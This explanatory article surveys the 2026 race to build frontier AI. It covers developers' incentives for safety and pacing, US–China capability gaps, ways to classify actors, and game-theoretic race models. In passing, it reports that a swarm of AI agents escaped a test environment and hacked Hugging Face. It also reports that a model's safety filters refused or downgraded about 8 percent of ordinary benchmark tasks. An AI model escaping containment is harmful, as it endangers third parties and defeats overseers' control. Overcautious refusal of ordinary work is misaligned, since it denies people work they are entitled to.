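# The actors in the race to build advanced AI and their incentives for safety

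## What is the race, and who is in it?

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Their main products are general-purpose models, which are programs that write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments back some of these companies and obstruct others. How careful each company is depends partly on how much it gives up by being careful, which differs a good deal between companies.

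Frontier AI means models at or near the highest capability of the day, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. Claude Fable 5.2, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, is a frontier model as of December 2026. The standard rises quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because its rivals had released new models.

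In a race, each actor's reward depends on reaching a capability before its rivals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely cited index of model ability in late October 2026 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*), and Claude Fable 5.2 passed it about two weeks later. The word "race" covers several contests at once. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that its contributors share no single definition of a race, and cites an article that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

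Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and testing that a developer spends on making a model less likely to cause harm. For example, Anthropic built Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on the same underlying model as its more restricted Claude Mythos 5 and added guardrails for public use, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without a full halt, so that safety work can keep up. A developer that could start training its next model in January is pacing if it waits until April so that testers can finish with the current one. The heads of several leading US developers called for pacing in September 2026. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the hope is to slow development just enough to get the guardrails right in time.

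### What safety costs, and when it pays for itself

Safety testing uses chips that could be training the next model or serving paying users, and the researchers who look for dangerous behaviour could be working on capabilities instead. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that a developer that holds back a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one.

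Safeguards can also annoy customers. When Fable 5's filters flag a request as risky, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Artificial Analysis saw this happen on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. These were benchmark tasks, not attacks, so the filters also affected some people doing ordinary work. OpenAI gave up sales more directly by limiting GPT-6 Cyber, a model that had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, to approved security customers, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

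Other safety work also helps a company make money. A model that invents figures or deletes the wrong files loses customers, so fixing it improves both safety and sales. Bengio and colleagues observe that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption. Incidents also damage reputations. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on a computer by themselves) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin puts that hack first among the events that made the public more alarmed. The alarm spread to OpenAI's rivals, so they bore some of the harm from the accident, and OpenAI had less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole did.

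As a rough rule, a company can recover the cost of safety work that prevents faults its paying customers would notice, but it recovers much less when the work protects people who aren't its customers.

### The hazard externality

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping the last round of tests and releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The developer would lose $200 billion of that, its entire market value, and other people would lose the remaining $1.8 trillion. The expected cost of releasing early is therefore $0.2 billion for the developer and $1.8 billion for everyone else. The developer still gains $0.8 billion on average, so it releases early. The developer and everyone else together lose $1 billion on average, or more if the extra earnings would otherwise have gone to a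 rival.

The $1.8 billion is the hazard externality, the part of the catastrophe risk created by one actor's speed that falls on everyone else. The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer may pay for safety work yet refuse to slow down. If extra testers could remove the added risk without delay, the developer would hire them for $100 million, because they would save it $200 million. It would not hire them for $500 million, although they would spare the world $2 billion of expected damage. At either price, it would still turn down the three-month wait.

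Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure. They argue that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many harms from AI fall on third parties. Courts could in principle make the developer pay for these harms. But it is hard to trace harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the developer, the firms that build on its model and the users. A court also cannot collect $2 trillion from a company worth $200 billion. The same report extends the trade-off between speed and safety to states, which may hesitate to adopt measures that slow their own industry if they think other countries will not follow. Most of this is tentative reasoning about incentives, not a measurement of how much the market underinvests in safety.

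### The main actors in December 2026

The table lists each developer's strongest publicly available model or model family. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Developer | Home | Owner | Main income | Latest leading model | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Public shareholders since November 2026 | Subscriptions and paid access to Claude | Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
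| OpenAI | US | A nonprofit foundation and outside investors | Subscriptions and paid access to its models | GPT-6.2 Astra | No |
| Google DeepMind | US (head office in the UK) | Alphabet | Advertising | Gemini 4 Carbon | No |
| Meta | US | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes | Advertising | Muse series | No |
| xAI | US | SpaceX | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Grok 4.8 | No |
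| Moonshot AI | China | Founders and outside investors | Subscriptions and paid access to Kimi | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | Startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Paid access for software developers; its chatbot is free | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | Public shareholders since January 2026 | AI models and services | GLM-5.3 | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Public shareholders | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen 4 | No; smaller Qwen models are |
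| Mistral | France | Founders and outside investors | Business contracts and subscriptions | Mistral Large 4 | Yes |

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tencent also build large models in China. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

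Whether a company releases its models' weights is only loosely related to its nationality. China's Alibaba sells access to Qwen 4 but does not release the weights. Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model from the American startup Thinking Machines, scores within two points of the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai in Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models (*开放权重模型比较*).

### How far apart are they?

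Analysts usually measure a gap in months. They run many models through the same tests, combine the results into one score, and calculate how long ago the leader first reached the laggard's current score. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same overall capabilities as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the gap six months.

The lag between developers is rarely that easy to measure, because models arrive in jumps and their scores seldom match. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, describes three methods: compare the lagging developer's model with the leader's next model above it, compare it with the next one below it, or draw smooth trend lines through both sets of scores and measure the gap between the lines. The choice of method affects the estimated lag. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026)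 relays a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, falls between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on narrow hacking tasks. The lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5's release and five if measured from Claude Opus 4.5's.

Among the leading US developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably between a few weeks and four months apart, and their order changes often. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after March 2023. No model has since led for much more than three months, though a company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own leading model. In Epoch's figures for mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, too close to tell which model was better.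 Google's best score was 155.1, about what Anthropic had reached in February, so Google was some four months behind. By the end of October, Google led a rival index from Artificial Analysis. xAI gained even more ground. Its Grok 4.3 Beta scored lower in April than GPT-5 had the previous August, but on September 1 Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's best model and five points behind Anthropic's.

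The gap between the United States and China is longer and steadier. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the US, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months on December 1, 2026. CAISI estimated about eight months from its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring. Six to seven months is probably the best estimate for the end of 2026.

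China's lag behind American developers may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests a lag of up to nine months, because the US has tightened access to rented chips and American developers have made distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder. This is more a projection than a measurement. A tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, covered in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, suggests a smaller gap. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had set 64 days earlier on an index that Artificial Analysis holds fixed over time. But on the same firm's current main index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, which looks like a gap of more than two months. Scores from different versions of the main index can't be compared,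 since Fable 5.1 fell from 66 to 53 within weeks when the firm changed its tests.

Estimates of the US lead over China in percent deserve more suspicion than estimates in months. Stanford's AI Index put the lead at 2.7 percent, as The Next Web reported in *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), and Bloomberg Intelligence found 3 percent on a benchmark called LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The two LiveBench scores were 81.1 and 83.4. When good models all score above 80 out of 100, a better model can't score much higher. Harder tests show larger gaps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint trial of 41 hacking tasks in which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest US models did so in 20 tasks on average.

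All these figures mostly cover models that outsiders can use, but Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems in-house.

### Why "Google" and "the US" are not single minds

Each row of the table lists a company, but several other parties influence what it does. The company trains the model and chooses the release date. A parent group may pay for this with money from an unrelated business and want the model in its own products. Interests can also differ within a group. For example, Google's Chrome team praised Gemini 4 Carbon for writing security fixes, so it has its own safety reason to want a strong model soon, even if a cautious researcher at Google DeepMind might prefer to wait.

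Investors push the companies that train AI to move quickly, though they train none themselves. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after the chief executives called for a slowdown, and sees the market's reaction as a strong incentive against acting on such calls. Anthropic became more exposed to that pressure on November 19, when it held what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever.

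The American chip supplier Nvidia, whose processors most developers want, earns more when every competitor spends more, and it need not care who wins. Its interests therefore differ from those of the US government, for which the winner matters. The Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese firms.

US government policy is also inconsistent. Some officials in the Trump administration reportedly wanted to slow the spread of Chinese models through trade blacklists, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, while the government's unpredictable decisions about access to the best American models drove customers towards Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, recalls hearing several people in Washington say that the US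 would be more comfortable with pacing if it were further ahead of China. When Qian asked them how far ahead would be enough, no one had a clear answer.

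## How can the actors be sorted?

Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, made the first systematic attempts to sort AI developers by traits that matter for safety. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) looked for every active project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) searched more widely and found 72 projects across 37 countries.

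### What the surveys found

Both surveys used only public information. In 2020 the researchers searched the web, academic journals, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and kept any project with a visible update since 2018. They recorded seven attributes of each project: type of institution, whether it published its code, military connections, country, stated goal, engagement with safety, and size. Some of these required judgment. For example, DeepMind listed climate change as an application, which could be a goal for humanity's sake or for nature's, and the researchers recorded it as being for humanity's.

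For-profit companies ran 45 of the 72 projects, 39 of them privately held and six listed on a stock exchange. Universities hosted 15, nonprofits six and governments three, while seven had no institution behind them. (Four projects are counted twice.) The 2017 survey had listed 20 projects at universities and 11 at private companies, but most of the growth in private companies since then came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked back at 2017 with their new methods, they found 32 private companies already active, so the real increase over three years was only seven.

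Eighteen projects had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the problem of safety without working on it, and four dismissed it. The researchers found no public position on safety for the other 38.

Three clusters stood out. The first was companies that said they wanted to benefit humanity and worked on safety. The second was academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and mostly ignored safety. The third was small companies with various goals and no visible safety work.

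The contrast between companies and universities is weaker than the clusters suggest. Of the 42 projects based purely in companies, 19 at least acknowledged safety problems (45 percent), compared with five of the 13 based purely in universities (38 percent). If one more of those 13 had done so, the universities would have had the higher share. Stated goals are also a poor guide to motives, since only three of the 45 corporate projects named profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that the real number may be larger.

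### What has gone out of date

The 2020 survey left out most of the leading developers of 2026. It excluded projects that worked only on deep learning (training large neural networks on data) unless they explicitly aimed at AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one. All the leading developers of 2026 rely on deep learning. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral are missing because they did not exist yet. The survey also checked Alibaba, Amazon and Apple carefully and found no AGI project at any of them.

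Projects have also grown. In 2020, a project with about 50 full-time staff counted as large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

Wanting to build AGI no longer sets a developer apart. Bloomberg's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that has become a rallying cry for the leading companies. More recent definitions are therefore based on what a company makes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any company that trains frontier systems from scratch or significantly extends the abilities of existing ones, regardless of what it hopes to build.

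The meaning of "open" has also changed. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project as open if it published any of its AGI code. Today the word usually means that a model's weights are public.

### Eight differences that should affect safety

The surveys recorded several attributes of each actor and looked for patterns, and that basic method still works. Eight attributes seem most useful for the race of 2026. For each, we can work out from incentives how it should affect an actor's safety investment and pacing, though the two effects often differ.

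A **stated goal** of safety should raise safety investment a little, because staff and customers can complain when a company breaks its word. It does less for pacing. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* quotes OpenAI's legal mission to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which a company could cite as a reason to move faster.

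**Beliefs about risk** probably matter more than goals. An actor that expects a catastrophe has reason to spend on safety and to slow down, unless it thinks its rivals would be more dangerous in the lead. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that falling behind in AI could become a bigger and longer-lasting national security problem than individual AI risks, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Someone who believes that is likely to resist slowing down, even if he funds plenty of testing.

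A company's **source of income** determines which safety work pays for itself. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If so, a company that sells to businesses should invest more in reliability than one that sells advertising. But advertising money should make it easier to wait, since the company can survive without AI revenue. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), about four times what Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. But Meta spent so much on data centres and equipment that its free cash flow was negative by $2.1 billion, and having bought so many chips, it has reason to use them rather than wait.

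**Ownership and control** can favor either speed or caution. Shareholders who can dismiss management will usually prefer speed. A founder who can't be outvoted may resist them, or may want to move even faster. Concentrated control therefore mostly makes the controlling person's beliefs matter more. Legal form also matters somewhat. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated mission and the interests of people the company affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this duty could lead some investors to discount Anthropic's shares.

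**Exposure to liability and reputational damage** should lead developers to invest more in safety, mainly against harms that a court or a journalist can trace to them. A rich company has more to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay damages, at least of the traditional kind. It also argues that, unless the law changes, developers are unlikely to be held liable for harms that arise when many AI systems interact. Liability gives a developer a reason to delay a risky release, but hardly any reason to slow its research.

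An actor's **position in the race** probably affects how fast it moves more than how much it invests in safety. An actor with a long lead can wait without losing it, but in a close race, waiting risks falling behind. The evidence on whether laggards take more risks needs separate treatment.

**Openness of weights** gives a developer more reason to test a model before release, because it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. It also gives the developer less reason to build safeguards, because users can strip them out. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, made a similar argument for keeping the Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*, early training had set off warnings about biological risk, and Meta could apply guardrails inside its own products that would disappear once the weights were public.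 Open weights also make pacing harder for everyone else, since rivals can build on them.

**Ties to a state** can strengthen or weaken an actor's incentives for safety, depending on whether the state demands tests or results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a project run by the US and its allies would have less reason to rush if its lead were clear, but that other states might respond by racing and cutting corners on safety. A government can also decline to test some models. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

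### Six working types

Eight attributes are too many to keep in mind for every actor, so it helps to group actors by the attribute that probably matters most for them. This gives six types:

- **Companies founded with a safety mission**, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where goals and beliefs should matter most.
- **Large technology groups**, such as Google and Meta, which can pay for AI out of another business.
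- **Chinese developers**, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which answer to Beijing and have limited access to American chips.
- **Open-weight developers**, such as Moonshot and Mistral, which give up control of a model when they release it.
- **The two leading states**, the United States and China, which can restrain their own developers but worry about each other.
- **Other states**, which mostly live with risks created elsewhere and have less power over the companies that create them.

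The types overlap. Alibaba is both a Chinese developer and a large technology group, and it releases the weights of its smaller models. Three of the four developers in the earlier table that release the weights of their leading models are Chinese, so it will be hard to tell whether their behaviour comes from being Chinese or from being open. Ownership also links the types. The State of AI, a website about the industry, reports that Google holds about 14 percent of Anthropic, so a large technology group profits when a mission-driven rival does well.

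Actors also move between types. Meta built its reputation on its open-weight Llama models. Muse Spark was its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a laptop, and said it would do the same for the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2. Three weeks later it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It therefore makes more sense to apply the label "open-weight" to individual models than to Meta as a developer.

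### Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek compared

The table places three developers on all eight dimensions as of December 2026. The entries for liability are judgments.

| Dimension | Anthropic | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | AGI |
| Source of income | Subscriptions and paid access to Claude | Advertising | Paid access for software developers |
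| Ownership and control | Listed; seven founders control 50.1% of votes on key matters | Listed; Zuckerberg controls the votes | Private; grew out of a hedge fund |
| Position in the race | At or near the front | Behind the US leaders | Roughly half a year or more behind |
| Liability and reputation | High: sells to businesses and has money to pay damages | High: 3.6 billion daily users | Lower abroad: many users run their own copies |
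| Beliefs about risk | Warns investors of possible existential risk | Stresses the danger of falling behind | Few public statements |
| Openness of weights | Closed | Mixed | Open |
| Ties to a state | Subject to US law and policy | Subject to US law; lobbies for looser rules on training data | Subject to Chinese law and US chip controls |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains that Anthropic's founders get their 50.1 percent through a single special share, which they vote by majority among themselves, so their beliefs should matter a lot. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers handle it irresponsibly. This concern and its business customers should lead Anthropic to invest heavily in safety,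 but its place near the front of a close race should make it reluctant to slow down alone.

The predictions for Meta are less clear. It has the money to wait, and it recently learned how much harming users can cost when it agreed in August to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle lawsuits over social media and teenagers' mental health. Zuckerberg also promised to give independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. But Meta trails its rivals, and Zuckerberg, its controlling shareholder, thinks falling behind is dangerous. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) listed no strategy at Meta for preventing an existential catastrophe, though it noted signs that the company had begun to engage with the subject.

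DeepSeek has little to gain from safeguards that its users can remove, and foreign courts have little power over it. Both suggest that it will invest less in safety, at least for risks outside China. Its pace may depend more on how many chips it can get than on any choice to slow down.

Readers can't tell from the table which company is the most careful overall, because it doesn't specify how much each row should count. A reader who gives most weight to beliefs will rank Anthropic first, while one who cares mainly about a company's ability to wait might prefer Meta.

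### Three hard cases

xAI could belong to two types. Elon Musk founded it after years of public warnings about the dangers of AI, which suggests a company with a safety mission. But its owner, SpaceX, can support it from other businesses, so its finances look like those of a unit inside a large technology group. Its relations with rivals are odder still. Anthropic has reportedly committed to paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power through 2029, or $15 billion a year. SpaceX therefore has an interest in Anthropic's success, while the chips that Anthropic rents are chips that xAI can't use to catch up. xAI fits best among the large technology groups, with the caveat that Musk's control of SpaceX makes his personal beliefs unusually important.

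Nvidia fits even less well. It sells chips to most of the competitors, and it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). It also releases its own open-weight models, Nemotron. Its models alone would make it an open-weight developer, but it earns far more from chips, so chip sales should determine its attitude to pacing. Nvidia should therefore mind a unilateral pause much less than a collective one, because if only one developer slows down, it can sell the chips to another. A frontier developer usually has the opposite preference. The six types miss this difference because they cover actors that build or govern AI but leave out suppliers.

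State-funded companies are hard to classify as either corporate or state actors. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed the Chinese search company Baidu as a corporate project, although it received government money meant to promote economic development. Humain, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, is closer to the state. A practical test is who could order a release postponed and who would pay for the delay. Baidu's managers can make that decision and its shareholders would bear much of the cost, so it belongs with the companies. The Saudi state could order a delay at Humain and would also pay for it, so Humain's behaviour should resemble the Saudi state's more than a startup's.

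### Motive or situation?

Goals and beliefs describe an actor's motives. Most of the other attributes describe its situation, such as how it earns money, who can sue it, and how close its rivals are. A third option is to sort actors by what they can do. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's research, maps key actors such as AI companies, chip suppliers, governments and standards bodies, along with the levers each could use. This map helps in deciding whom to lobby or regulate, but it doesn't explain why an actor would want to use its levers.

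One reason to sort actors by motive is that their situations leave them room to choose. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, and ordinary shareholders can't outvote its founders. A company like that could give up some profit for safety if its leaders wanted to. Motives also help predict what an actor would do if its situation changed. If every major developer agreed to slow down, a developer that fears catastrophe should be more likely to keep its word than one that sees the agreement as a nuisance.

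Sorting actors by motive is difficult mainly because outsiders can't observe motives directly and almost everyone claims good ones. More than half of the projects in the 2020 survey said they wanted to benefit humanity. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that intend to build AGI, but that shared goal does little to distinguish them. Income, ownership and test scores are easier to check. A company's situation can also explain why it acts like others with different ideals. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work inside the company) unilaterally, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors.

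Those two promises differ mainly in what they would cost. Evaluators cost little compared with losing the lead, so a company that cares about safety can pay for them even in a close race. If it slowed down alone, it might lose its business. A company's motives are therefore probably the better guide to how much it will invest in safety, while its situation is probably the better guide to whether it will slow down.

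## Why would a developer that fears catastrophe still hurry?

A developer can believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still rush to build it, because it expects someone else to build it anyway. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this predicament as a small mathematical game, which economists still use as a starting point for modeling AI races.

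### A race between two teams

In the game, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and the others never finish. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk depends only on the winner's level of safety.

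Two other numbers describe the race. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

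If a team wins with probability p, its expected payoff is p·s + (1 − p)(1 − e)·s′, where s′ is the rival's safety level. Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The amount of safety they choose follows in a few steps:

1. The teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time.
2. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its score goes up by ε and its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ.
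3. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so turning a loss into a win is worth se. The cut therefore gains the team ε·se/μ.
4. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and now its winning AI is more dangerous. That costs it ε/2.
5. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(2e). If this comes out above 1, both teams choose complete safety.

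With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, there would be no risk of disaster, each would still win half the time, and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither can get it by being careful alone.

### More teams, and better-informed ones

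With n teams, the formula becomes s = μ/(en), so safety falls as more teams join or enmity grows. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
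| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak will skimp on safety, since it is unlikely to win any other way. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ instead of the s(1 − e) it would get by losing. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 20 percent.

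Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, more teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

### The least fearful player decides

All the teams in that game fear disaster equally. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), some players can fear it more than others, and any player can cause it, whether or not that player wins. Each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more competitive, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses.

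A player that is stricter than the loosest one therefore gives up some chance of winning without making the world any safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and the player who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe determines how reckless they are.

In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then

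P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

Here N is the number of players, α is how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology, and π is the value of winning to the least fearful player, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as −1. Suppose π is 0.1. Then even this player would accept an extra percentage point of catastrophe risk only if it raised their chance of winning by at least ten points. With two players and α = 3, the chance of catastrophe is still about 7 percent. It rises to 42 percent with α = 30, when a small technical edge nearly settles the contest.

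In this model, the risk is highest with two competitors. At α = 30, it falls from 42 percent with two players to 39 percent with three and 32 percent with five. With more players, being slightly more reckless is less likely to beat everyone else, while a catastrophe is just as deadly for the player who causes it. These figures assume that the players settle on the safest equilibrium, but it is also always an equilibrium for everyone to be completely reckless.

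### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

A year later, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If the industry's total resources are fixed, adding firms leads each one to put a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

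The two conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about resources. In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions don't directly use up resources, so new players don't reduce what anyone has available for safety. The later model is probably closer to an industry in which developers compete for the same chips and researchers.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda argues in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

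Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 30 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. A firm that loses to a rival expects −12, because it faces the same risk of doom with no chance of the prize. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would leave them all at 0, but each would rather build it than let a rival do so. With these payoffs, even the winner expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI once the chance of doom exceeds 25 percent, and extra firms can push the risk past that point.

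Making doom worse wouldn't change the firm's choice. If doom meant a loss of 3,000 instead of 30, winning would still be worth exactly 6 more than losing, because the loss from doom is subtracted from both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the loss cancels out in the same way in a model of when to deploy AGI, and concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from racing. But the loss cancels out only if the firm's own caution doesn't affect the risk. If a developer's restraint made doom noticeably less likely, the developer would have a reason to hold back, and the worse doom was, the stronger that reason would be.

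This account fits executives who warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that their companies may support regulation because common limits would relieve the pressure on all of them. But a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals might ask for the same rules, so a public call for regulation is weak evidence of a company's fears.

### Everyone would stop if everyone else did

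At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model of two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently.

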